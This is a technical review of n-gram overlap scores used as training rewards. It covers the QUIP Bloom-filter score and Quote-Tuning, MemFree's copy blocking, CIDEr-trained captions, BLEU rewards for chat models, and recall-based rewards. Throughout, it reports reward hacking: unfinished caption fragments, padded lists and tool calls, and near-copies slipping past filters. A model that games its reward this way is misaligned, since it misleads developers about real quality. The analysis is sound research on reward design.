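*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) suggests that developers publish a compact record of each training corpus, called a Data Portrait, so that anyone can test whether the corpus contains a given text. Marone and Van Durme built one for the Pile from a Bloom filter. Their program cuts the corpus into consecutive pieces of 50 characters and stores each piece in about 14 bits. The result takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text. To look up a passage, the program tests every run of 50 characters in it. A copied passage of 99 characters or more contains at least one complete stored piece, so it always produces a match.

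Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, used a Data Portrait of Wikipedia to define a score called QUIP, short for Quoted Information Precision. It is the share of an answer's 25-character n-grams that the filter accepts:

QUIP = (25-grams in the answer that the filter accepts) / (all 25-grams in the answer).

An answer of L characters has L − 24 n-grams of 25 characters, each about five words long. Like BLEU, the score is a precision, but the reference text is all of Wikipedia. Weller and colleagues estimate that a conventional hash table for that much text would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. On a sample of 100 million n-grams, the hash table used 68 times as much memory as the Bloom filter. Unlike the portrait of the Pile, this filter has to store n-grams from every starting position, because otherwise a copied page would match at only one position in 25.

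The researchers first computed QUIP scores for 1,000 Wikipedia pages, which averaged 99.9%, and 1,000 random documents from the Pile, which averaged 17.0%. They then sorted model answers to factual questions into four bands by score and read 50 from each. They found hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in 20% of answers scoring below 0.25, 22% between 0.25 and 0.5, 12% between 0.5 and 0.75, and 6% above 0.75.

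Nobody had trained the models that wrote these answers to raise QUIP, so the correlation may not hold after such training. A model might both quote more and make fewer mistakes on topics that its training text covers often. Weller and colleagues found higher QUIP scores on questions about entities that frequently appear together in that text. If coverage explains the correlation, teaching a model to quote more would not by itself make it more accurate.

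Their experiments show that a prompt can increase quoting while lowering accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, their best prompt raised ChatGPT's QUIP from 32.8 to 37.0 and its accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%. Another prompt, which introduced the answer as a direct quote from Wikipedia, raised QUIP to 33.8 but lowered accuracy to 27.6%.

### From scores to preference pairs

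Zhang and colleagues started with Llama2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 20,000 questions from Natural Questions. They built the training data in four steps:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each question.
2. The program computes the QUIP of each answer and sorts the answers by score.
3. It looks for pairs that meet two constraints. The preferred answer's QUIP must be more than 0.1 higher than the rejected answer's, and their lengths in tokens must differ by less than 10% of the shorter one.
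4. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average QUIP. If none do, it drops the question.

Because of the last step, the rejected answer usually quotes a fair amount too. Almost every prompt yields a pair: 20,000 prompts gave 19,989.

Zhang and colleagues took the preferred answers from the model's own outputs, although using Wikipedia passages would have been simpler. They did so partly because preference optimization works better on outputs the model might produce itself. They also expected quotations inside a model's answer to fit the question better than passages inserted from outside.

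In one example pair, both answers correctly say that *Jeopardy!* is older than *Wheel of Fortune* and give the same years. The preferred answer uses the phrase "created by Merv Griffin and first aired in 1964" and has a QUIP of 31.4%. The rejected one has "created in 1964 by Merv Griffin" and a QUIP of 2.0%. Much of the difference is therefore in the wording, although the rejected answer also names a second creator for *Wheel of Fortune*.

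Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a question x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The constant β determines how far the model has to move: at the value they used, 0.05, the bracket must reach 20 to bring the loss down to 0.31. The loss depends on which answer had the higher QUIP, but not on the size of the gap. After training, the model favored the answer with more quotation in 86.3% of pairs that it had not seen.

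### What the training changed

The table gives results for Natural Questions and for ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model was not trained on ELI5. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and lower values mean more predictable text. QUIP and ROUGE-L are percentages, and length is in tokens.

| Questions | Method | QUIP | ROUGE-L | Perplexity | Length |
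|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Starting model | 34.9 | 22.4 | 4.96 | 115.9 |
| Natural Questions | Best of 32 by QUIP | 50.4 | 23.3 | 4.40 | 110.2 |
| Natural Questions | Quote-Tuning | 54.5 | 24.2 | 3.78 | 117.6 |
| Natural Questions | Quote-Tuning, no length constraint | 53.6 | 24.4 | 3.88 | 105.9 |
| ELI5 | Starting model | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.93 | 179.8 |
| ELI5 | Best of 32 by QUIP | 37.6 | 18.7 | 3.72 | 173.8 |
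| ELI5 | Quote-Tuning | 41.4 | 18.3 | 3.55 | 179.6 |
| ELI5 | Quote-Tuning, no length constraint | 40.5 | 18.6 | 3.84 | 154.3 |

On Natural Questions, the tuned model's single answers quoted more than the best of 32 answers from the starting model. The increase carried over to ELI5, where QUIP rose by about 15 points. Three other models, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Starling families, gained 10 to 15 points on Natural Questions. The largest gain was in continuing Wikipedia passages, where QUIP rose from 25.7 to 59.2 for Llama2-7B without chat training.

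Without the length constraint, answers became 9% shorter on Natural Questions and 14% shorter on ELI5, although the reward does not include length. The starting model's answers to Natural Questions had the highest average QUIP at around 100 tokens, so the preferred answers clustered near that length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned this length along with the quoting. The constraint removed most of the length difference within each pair and slightly improved QUIP. It also prevented the shortening, though not for Llama 3.1, whose answers still became 13% shorter.

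### What the measures show about quality

The ROUGE-L and BARTScore results fit a change of style at least as well as a change in quality. ROUGE-L rose from 22.4 to 24.2 on Natural Questions, where the reference answers are paragraphs from Wikipedia, the same source the model is rewarded for quoting. A model that learned only to sound more like Wikipedia would probably also score higher there. On ELI5, where the reference answers come from Reddit, ROUGE-L fell from 18.8 to 18.3. BARTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer with its reference, also improved slightly on Natural Questions and worsened slightly on ELI5.

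The drop in perplexity is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured it on the question-answering tasks with Llama2-7B, a close relative of the model they tuned, and they presume that Llama 2's training data included Wikipedia. Text that a model has seen before is more predictable to it, so quotations would lower perplexity even in a bad answer. They attribute the improvement to Wikipedia's carefully edited prose, and both explanations may be partly right. For passage continuation, they used Mistral-7B instead to avoid this bias, and perplexity still fell from 9.03 to 5.39. Ordinary fine-tuning on real Wikipedia passages raised it to 9.58. The model tuned to quote thus wrote much more predictable text than the one fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages, possibly because it relied on very common phrases.

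TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood, gives more direct evidence of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-3 models to grade the answers. After Quote-Tuning, the share of truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 61.8%, while the share of informative ones fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. Some of the gain came from the model declining to answer. For example, when asked whether rats are good at cooking, it replied that it had no information about their cooking abilities, which counts as truthful but uninformative. But the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose, from 46.6% to 51.5%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version, where a model cannot decline, rose from 30.2% to 32.8%. Quote-Tuning seems to have made the model somewhat more truthful on these questions. On four tests of general ability, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

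QUIP tracks the quality of individual answers only loosely. The starting model named LeBron James as the player with the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. The tuned model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and QUIP rose from 3.9 to 60.6. However, when asked for the top speed of a Wi-Fi standard, the starting model gave the right answer in one short sentence and scored 7.1, while the tuned model gave the same figure with background on the standard and scored 32.3. On the origin of the phrase "monkey's uncle", QUIP rose from 33.0 to 52.9, even though the tuned model dated the phrase to "the late 19th or early 20th century" and the reference text puts it after 1925.

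Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that QUIP does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. A quotation of L characters contributes L − 24 matches. In a 500-character answer, one quotation of 284 characters gives 260 matches out of 476, or 55%, and ten separate quotations of 50 characters each give the same score. A reader could look up the long passage in the first answer, but the second may get the facts linking its quotations wrong, even though every quotation is in Wikipedia. The tuned model's average of 54.5 is compatible with either kind of answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that more quotation leaves readers with less to verify, but they did not test this with readers.

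### How large the hash error is

Hash collisions can also make QUIP too high. At 14 bits per item, the formula for a Bloom filter gives a false-positive rate of 0.6185^14, or about 0.1%. A 500-character answer has 476 n-grams. If none is in Wikipedia, the expected number of false hits is 476 × 0.001, or about 0.5. The chance of at least one is 38%, but each hit adds only 1/476 to the score, or 0.2 percentage points. On average, hash errors therefore raise QUIP by at most 0.1 percentage points.

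Measurements on real text agree with the formula. Marone and Van Durme looked up newspaper articles from August 2023 in their portrait of the Pile, which dates from 2020. They designed the filter for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and, by searching the text of the Pile, measured an actual rate of 0.07%. All the matches were isolated, with no chains of successive pieces.

Long runs of false hits are unlikely because neighboring 25-grams have independent hash values, even though they share 24 characters. A false hit on one therefore does not make a false hit on the next more likely. The chance that three particular absent n-grams in a row all pass is 0.001³, or one in a billion. A real quotation of 50 characters produces 26 matches in a row, which false hits would almost never produce. Marone and Van Durme also argue that the probability of a chain of false hits falls exponentially with its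 length.

This reasoning, like the stated false-positive rate, holds only for text that does not depend on the filter. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) adds that the share of false positives among the items will be close to that rate only if the items are distinct. A phrase that a model repeats in thousands of answers counts as only one item.

The answers that Zhang and colleagues used for training meet the condition because the starting model wrote them before the filter influenced it. Hash errors also had almost no effect on which answers the program paired. For the program to pair two 500-character answers, their match counts must differ by more than 47, and the chance that an answer has ten or more false hits is about one in ten billion.

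The tuned model's answers no longer strictly meet the condition, because training used the filter's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model with the same score they used for training and report no comparison with an exact search of Wikipedia. Still, hash errors are very unlikely to explain the rise from 34.9 to 54.5. For hash errors alone to produce it, the filter would have to accept 30% of the n-grams in the tuned model's answers that are absent from Wikipedia, 300 times the stated rate.

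### Stock phrases match for real

Real but uninformative matches, such as those on common phrases, are far more frequent than hash errors. The random documents from the Pile had an average QUIP of 17%, about 170 times what the false-positive rate would produce. A few of these documents may have been copies of Wikipedia pages, since the Pile includes Wikipedia, but many of the matches were probably ordinary phrases. For example, "In the United States and", with the space after it, is exactly 25 characters long. In one of the newspaper articles, Marone and Van Durme found a genuine 50-character match consisting of the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" with its punctuation.

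These matches are more common with shorter n-grams. In a large sample of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character n-grams also occurred elsewhere in the sample, compared with 7.5% of 25-character n-grams and 1.6% of 50-character ones. They chose 50 characters for their portrait partly for this reason. Weller and colleagues chose 25 for QUIP because it gave meaningful results in their tests.

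Neither a secret key nor more memory would help. Lowering the Pile portrait's false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would increase its size from 27 to about 36 gigabytes, but every stock phrase in the corpus would still match.

### How hard the training pushed

Quote-Tuning applied only mild optimization pressure. The filter scored 640,000 answers, all from the starting model, and Zhang and colleagues trained on the resulting pairs once. They never scored new answers from the partly trained model to use in further training. Online reinforcement learning would have done this, and if the model had begun to use a wrongly accepted phrase more often, the filter's scores would have repeatedly reinforced it.

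The experiment therefore shows that a Bloom filter can provide a useful training signal, but it does not test whether the signal stays useful under sustained optimization. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the additional matches came from long quotations or from stock phrases. Much stronger training on other rewards based on n-gram overlap did increase the use of stock phrases.

No public report appears to describe a policy learning a Bloom filter's hash false positives, although a brief search could have missed one. Gupta and Joshi's recent survey of verifier errors sorts verifiers into programs that compare final answers, programs that run the output, and language models that judge it. None of these groups covers filters that test whether text is in a corpus. The lack of reports may mean only that few people have trained on such filters and that those who did had no reason to look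 for collisions.

Judging by the size of the reward, QUIP would probably give a model little incentive to learn collisions. An n-gram that passes because of a collision adds 0.2 points to a 500-character answer, the same as an n-gram that really is in Wikipedia. Real matches are much easier for the model to find, because it was trained on Wikipedia and has no information about the hash values. A verifier that gave the full reward for a single match would create a much stronger incentive to repeat a collision.

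### Blocking matches instead of rewarding them

Ippolito and colleagues used their Bloom filter for the opposite purpose, to stop a model from copying its training data. Their method, MemFree, sets a token's probability to zero if the token would complete a 10-token sequence in the filter. Most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes.

MemFree nearly eliminated exact copying. A six-billion-parameter model from the open GPT-Neo family, given the beginnings of documents from its training data, continued more than 12,000 of them word for word. With MemFree, it did so for only four. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so Ippolito and colleagues had left their n-grams out of the filter to save space.

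Near-copies still got through the filter. After the program blocked one token, the model often chose a close substitute and then continued with the original text. Some outputs differed from the training document by about one token in eleven. Others had a spelling mistake, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and". The model had memorized the passage well enough that its next-best choices stayed close to the original, so it got around the filter without being trained to.

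Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which at the time could block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Copilot did not complete a famous function from a video game when the prompt used the original variable names. When the names were in French, it wrote the same algorithm with French names. In other cases the prompt was unchanged, and Copilot's output passed the filter because its spacing or capitalization differed slightly from the public code.

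Hash errors matter more for MemFree than for QUIP, because a single false hit is enough to block a token. Ippolito and colleagues looked up the reference answers of standard benchmarks in the filter to see how often it would interfere with legitimate text. In summaries of scientific papers, only 1.4% of the 10-token sequences matched, but 87% of the summaries contained at least one match. The filter's false-positive rate was 1%, so about seven in ten of the matching sequences were probably collisions. Changing one token rarely ruins a summary, and the researchers observed no effect on the usefulness of the model's output.

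### Texts that an n-gram filter had removed

An n-gram filter can also fail to remove a text from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens for which the model, given the first half, reproduced the second half exactly. They removed these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

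When only exact copies of the 50-token passages were removed, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages. The strictest filter removed any 50-token window that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and the model could still complete about 1% of them.

Liu and colleagues investigated passages that the new model still produced after exact filtering, and for each one they found near-duplicates in the training data that the filter had missed. Stricter filters removed more of these near-duplicates, and the passages that remained were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the exact sequence. The researchers also fine-tuned models on altered copies of a new text, for example with some tokens replaced at random. No copy shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original, but several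 models learned to complete the original word for word.

Exact matching limits a quoting reward in a similar way. Changing one character in the middle of a 500-character quotation removes 25 of its 476 matches. If one character in every 25 differs, no matches remain and QUIP falls to zero, even though 96% of the characters are the same. An accurate paraphrase may also score zero. Weller and colleagues therefore describe QUIP as a lower bound on how much of an answer comes from the source, which is reasonable for text from a model with no incentive to raise the score. However, QUIP can also overstate useful quotation, because it gives a stock phrase the same credit as a passage that supports the answer.

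## N-gram overlap as a reward, from image captions to chatbots

Quote-Tuning scored one set of answers and trained on them once. Image captioning is a harder test of n-gram overlap, because researchers trained captioning models directly on CIDEr for years.

### Captions trained on CIDEr

A captioning model of the mid-2010s combined an image-recognition network with a small recurrent network that wrote the caption one word at a time. Developers trained it to predict the next word of human captions. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, added a second stage that rewards whole captions:

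1. The model samples a caption, picking each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. It writes another caption by always taking the most likely word, as it would in use.
3. A program scores both against the human captions with CIDEr-D.
4. Training makes the sampled caption more likely if it scored higher than the other one, and less likely if it scored lower.

The second caption's score plays the same role as the group average in GRPO. Rennie and colleagues trained on about 113,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with five human captions per photograph. On the collection's public evaluation server, they raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7. (Papers report CIDEr on a scale that can exceed 100.) In their own tests, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR (another overlap score) also rose. By 2020 the method was the standard way to train captioning models, according to *A Better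 Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020). Researchers had also applied it to summarization and speech recognition.

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained models this way and looked at how the captions ended. After reinforcement learning, 46.44% of one model's captions stopped at a fragment such as "with a", "on a" or "of a", whereas none had before. The caption "a tall building with a clock tower with a" scored 160.1, far above the model's average.

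Guo and colleagues then removed the fragments and scored the captions again. The table shows CIDEr scores for a plain model and for one with attention, which lets the model weight different parts of the image as it generates the caption. The last two columns show scores for two remedies described below.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, fragments removed | With 4-gram prior | With neural prior |
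|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 | 102.0 | 105.9 |

Removing the fragments lowered the CIDEr score by around 6% for the plain model and 5% for the other, erasing nearly half of each model's gain from reinforcement learning. Removing them also lowered BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, so a developer who trained on CIDEr and checked the results with these other overlap scores would have missed the problem.

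### Why a fragment raises the score

*A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (Elhagry and Kadaoui, 2021) attributes the fragments to CIDEr's penalty on short captions and the low weight it gives common phrases. A model can therefore lengthen a short caption with common words and incur little penalty.

For example, one caption, "a man doing a trick on a skateboard on a", scored 146.5. CIDEr-D multiplies the similarity between a generated caption and a reference caption by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in their lengths. If the reference has eleven words, the caption without its final "on a" has eight, so d is 3 and the multiplier is 0.88. With "on a", d is 1 and the multiplier is 0.99. The ending therefore raises the score by 12%, not counting any change in the similarity.

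The ending barely changes the single-word similarity. CIDEr weights each n-gram by the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose reference captions contain it. Suppose "a" occurs in captions for every image, "on" for half of them, "man" for a third, "doing" for one in 20, and "trick" and "skateboard" for one in 50 each. The weight is 0 for "a", 0.69 for "on" and 3.9 for "skateboard". If the reference does not have a second "on", adding one lowers the single-word similarity by only 1.7%. After the length multiplier, the single-word part of the score is still about 10% higher than without the ending.

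CIDEr also compares runs of two, three and four words. The ending adds some rarer runs, such as "skateboard on a", which lower the similarity if they are missing from the reference and can raise it if they are present. This may explain why the models produced such common continuations. Human captions of the same photograph may share "on a" but then name different things, so a caption that stops before the noun can match several of them without risking a wrong word.

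These endings are boilerplate n-grams. CIDEr's weights reduce the credit for matching them, but they also reduce how much adding them lowers the score. The length penalty then makes adding them worthwhile.

The reward also depends on whether the scoring program counts the special marker that models write to end a caption. Some programs leave it out, and Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, found that this omission lets a model gain up to 4.1 points of CIDEr-D from trivial fragments. If the program counts the marker as a word, a caption that ends in "with a" contains the pair "a" plus marker. Human captions almost never contain that pair, so the fragment probably lowers the score more than it raises it. Hu and colleagues complain that a lack of transparency about this choice makes published scores hard to compare.

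### Limiting the model to attested phrases

Guo and colleagues kept the reward and limited what the model could write. They collected every four-word sequence that occurs at least five times in the training captions. During reinforcement learning, the model could choose a word only if it completed one of these sequences. This n-gram prior is the reverse of MemFree. It cut the model's choices at each step from more than 9,000 words to 56 on average, and training took about half as long.

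The prior eliminated the fragments but lowered CIDEr by 5.1 points for the plain model and 3.7 for the one with attention, compared with unrestricted training. Both models still scored slightly higher than the unrestricted models with their fragments trimmed. A prior based on three-word sequences also eliminated the fragments but scored a little lower than trimming alone.

Guo and colleagues reduced the drop in score by using a better language model, a small neural network trained on the captions, to rule out improbable next words. With this prior and attention, the captioning model scored 105.9 without any fragments, about the same as with unrestricted training. On the public server, however, it scored 104.3, while the unrestricted model scored 109.3 with fragments in 72.7% of its captions.

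Ten volunteers compared captions from the 4-gram model and the unrestricted model for 200 images. They preferred the 4-gram model's caption 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, and rated the two about equal 349 times. The 4-gram model's lead was modest, even though the unrestricted model left more than 40% of its captions unfinished. Perhaps the volunteers cared more about whether a caption described the picture than about whether it was complete.

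### Summaries, translations and speech

Rewards based on ROUGE and BLEU had similar effects on other tasks. Guo and colleagues cite earlier summarization work in which training on ROUGE alone produced high-scoring text that was very hard to read. Gehrmann says these rewards generally produce relevant words without fluent context. Some developers combined the reward with ordinary next-word training or added handwritten rewards for other qualities. Later scores that compared meaning instead of wording greatly reduced the problem.

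Training on one overlap score can lower the others, even when it causes no obvious defects. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model to answer spoken questions, using BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE in turn as the reward. Each reward produced the best result on its own score but usually lowered the others. BLEU produced the best average.

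### BLEU as a reward for chat models

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU worked surprisingly well as a reward for chat models. Researchers had long considered it unsuitable for open-ended writing, where good answers to the same prompt can share few words.

They first tested how often BLEU agrees with people. They took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, and had several language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, the answer with the higher BLEU score was also the user's choice in 74.2% of cases. Two reward models, which developers had trained on human preferences, agreed with users in 76.7% and 77.6% of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the second.)

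Always choosing the longer answer agreed with users in 65.1% of cases. Chance agreement is 50%, so length alone accounts for more than 60% of BLEU's advantage over chance. BLEU's agreement with users also depended on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement, while references from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than length alone. BLEU did poorly in mathematics, where equivalent answers can look different.

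Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the Tülu 3 collection, which includes a reference answer for each. People wrote 45% of these references, and language models wrote the rest. The researchers chose the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores and made one training pass over them with GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with the smaller reward model, with random rewards, and with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict the reference answers word by word.

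The table gives average scores on four benchmarks where another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged the answers. The Llama model needed supervised fine-tuning on the full 50,000 prompts before any of these methods, so its starting score includes the effect of that fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Random reward | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
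| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | not tested | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU achieved about 90% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 60% on the smaller one. On Llama it did slightly better than the reward model but worse than supervised fine-tuning. The random rewards helped little or did harm, so the gains came from BLEU, not just from running GRPO. BLEU was up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model.

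### Signs of hacking

Chang and colleagues looked for signs that the models had learned to exploit BLEU, and the clearest change they found was in how answers began. After BLEU training, 27.1% of answers from the larger Qwen model and 51.6% from the smaller one began with "Certainly!", a word the models rarely used before training. It appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so it could hardly have raised BLEU. Training with the reward model had a similar effect, and "Sure!" began 35.2% of the larger model's answers and 70.6% of the smaller one's. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a tendency the Qwen models already had. Llama's answers did not show this change.

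Other checks found no loss of quality. BLEU training produced less verbose and less repetitive answers than supervised fine-tuning. On creative writing tasks, the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model. On an automatic measure that checks the individual claims in an answer, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the others on two sets of questions and level with the model trained with the reward model on a third.

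Two co-authors who had not set up the comparison also judged 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which training had produced which. The researchers had first removed openers such as "Certainly!" from the answers. One judge rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5%, and preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5%. The judges agreed only moderately. This evidence suggests that the two models were close, but it is too limited to establish that they were equally good.

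### Why BLEU training fared better

Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. No experiment separates the effects of these factors. The amount of training and the choice of measurements may have mattered as much.

A strong language model already writes fluently, so its samples contain few broken sentences for training to reinforce. Consistent with this, the weaker starting models benefited less from BLEU. But a model that starts out fluent can still learn to write fragments. The captioning models produced none before reinforcement learning when their captions were built from likely words. Random sampling during training presumably produced a few, and the reward then made them common.

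Better references make BLEU scores agree more with human judgments, but the evidence that they improve training is weak. Across five models that wrote references, the correlation between this agreement and the trained model's performance was only 0.34. The length of the references may matter more than their quality. Two extra words lengthen an eight-word caption by 25% but a 300-word answer by less than 1%, so a trick that depends on length raises the reward much less in a long answer.

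The chat models also received much less training. Each run scored 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 answers. Guo and colleagues reduced the learning rate only after ten passes without improvement, and each pass covered more than 80,000 images. Their runs therefore probably scored at least 800,000 captions, or at least 20 times as many. Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore longer training, which would be the most direct test of whether BLEU remains safe under strong optimization pressure.

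The two studies also measured different things. Guo and colleagues counted one defect, the fragments, while Chang and colleagues relied mainly on a language model's overall judgment. That judge would probably catch an unfinished sentence but might miss a subtler habit or reward a familiar style. Many of the reference answers came from models such as ChatGPT, and the judge also came from OpenAI, so resembling the references could have raised the scores. However, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the same references, scored lower on both Qwen models, so style alone is unlikely to explain the gains. Counting which phrases became more frequent during training would help settle the question.

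### Rewards that pay for padding

BLEU lowers the score when an output contains words that match nothing in the reference. A reward based only on recall measures how much of the desired content appears in an output, so adding more never lowers the score. A model that can't identify the desired content can therefore still score well by including everything.

A reward with a precision term can still favor long lists. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos without a fixed list of labels. The reward was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To avoid penalizing "joyful" when the human label was "happy", the scoring program first merged synonyms and then grouped related emotions into broader categories. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words, because synonyms fell into the same group and didn't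 lower precision, while each additional word gave it another chance to match a label.

Guessing can raise the average F1 even when the words belong to different groups. Suppose one of two equally likely groups is correct. If the model names one, its F1 is either 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If it names both, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is always 0.67. With three equally likely groups, naming one gives an average of 0.33, and naming all three gives 0.5.

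Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplied the reward by a factor below 1 when the model wrote more words than there were human labels. For nine words and three labels, the factors were 0.14, 0.33 and 0.5. All three penalties stopped the long lists, though the strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The penalties lowered the benchmark score from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. This small drop may overstate the loss in quality, because the benchmark uses the same F1 score that long lists inflate.

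The effect can be extreme when the reward has no precision term. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a model trained to use chemistry software and rewarded for the share of the necessary calls it made. It averaged 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, when only 3.15 were necessary. In 97% of cases, it used up its allowance of calls without answering. With any of three rewards based on F1, the average stayed within 0.1 of the correct number.

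Rewarding a match with the wrong thing can also encourage padding. In *CoRe* (2026), a model rewrote search queries, and a program rewarded it based on how relevant videos were to the new query. The program gave slightly higher scores for shared keywords, so the model learned to add clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The program also cut off long queries before scoring them, so the reward did not fall when queries grew past the limit.

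### Adding a precision term

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. A language model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. About 90% of the items in their training data require something to be present and few require anything to be absent, so the reward mostly measures recall.

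To measure precision, they split each answer into sentences and counted those that were factually correct and necessary for a rubric item. If several sentences addressed the same item, they shared the credit, so repetition earned nothing extra. The new reward was the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table shows results on medical questions. The win rate is how often a language model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

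| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Recall | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Recall, with two general items against padding and errors | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Precision and recall | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Training on recall made the answers cover more of the rubric, but the judge almost always preferred the original ones. Adding two items that asked for necessary and correct content hardly helped, perhaps because many other items still rewarded length. Adding the precision term kept most of the gain in recall and made the answers much better overall. Ryu and colleagues used language models as judges throughout, though they found similar results with a second set of judging instructions.

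A precision term can also be too small. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) describes a task in which the best answer is the smallest sufficient set of items. The original reward led to padding. It gave a weight of 0.25 to recall, 0.25 to sufficiency, 0.15 to precision and 0.20 to an exact answer. Suppose that three items are needed. Ignoring a small penalty for gathering information, an answer with all three plus three unnecessary items earned 0.725, while an answer with only two of the three earned 0.467, so when in doubt it was better to add items than to leave one out. The revised reward gives half of its weight to an exact answer and deducts 0.05 for each unnecessary item. The padded answer now earns 0.275 and the incomplete one 0.317. An exact answer earns 1 under both versions.

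Longer training can expose further flaws in a reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to criticize answers, with a reward for matching human criticisms. When the reward was recall, the model wrote far too many criticisms. F1 worked better at first, but after more training the model began to repeat identical criticisms, which raised its reward while its final judgments got worse. The researchers then instructed the language model that computed the similarity to check for repetition before scoring.

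### Measuring the damage exactly

In most of these cases, researchers had to judge the real quality of outputs with another imperfect measure. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can compute that quality exactly. A small rule-based program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a second program can find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

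Arunkumar and colleagues then used several flawed verifiers to train a four-billion-parameter language model to explain decisions by naming the features responsible. During training, they also computed an oracle reward for every output. This reward, which they call faithfulness, was the F1 score of the named features against the minimal sufficient reasons, minus penalties for overlong explanations and wrong decisions.

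One verifier rewarded explanations that named enough features to determine the decision. Naming every feature is always enough, so this verifier could not detect explanations padded with unnecessary features. After 150 training steps, the average score it gave on new decision programs was 0.940, but true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the oracle reward instead raised faithfulness to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

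In two runs with the sufficiency verifier, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. One explanation listed eight features where three were enough. If the other five were irrelevant, its precision was 3/8 and its F1 was 0.55, but it still received the maximum score. The explanations used fewer words even as they named more features, so a length penalty would not have stopped the padding. A verifier that measured only recall had a similar effect, with its score reaching 0.974 while true faithfulness fell to 0.692.

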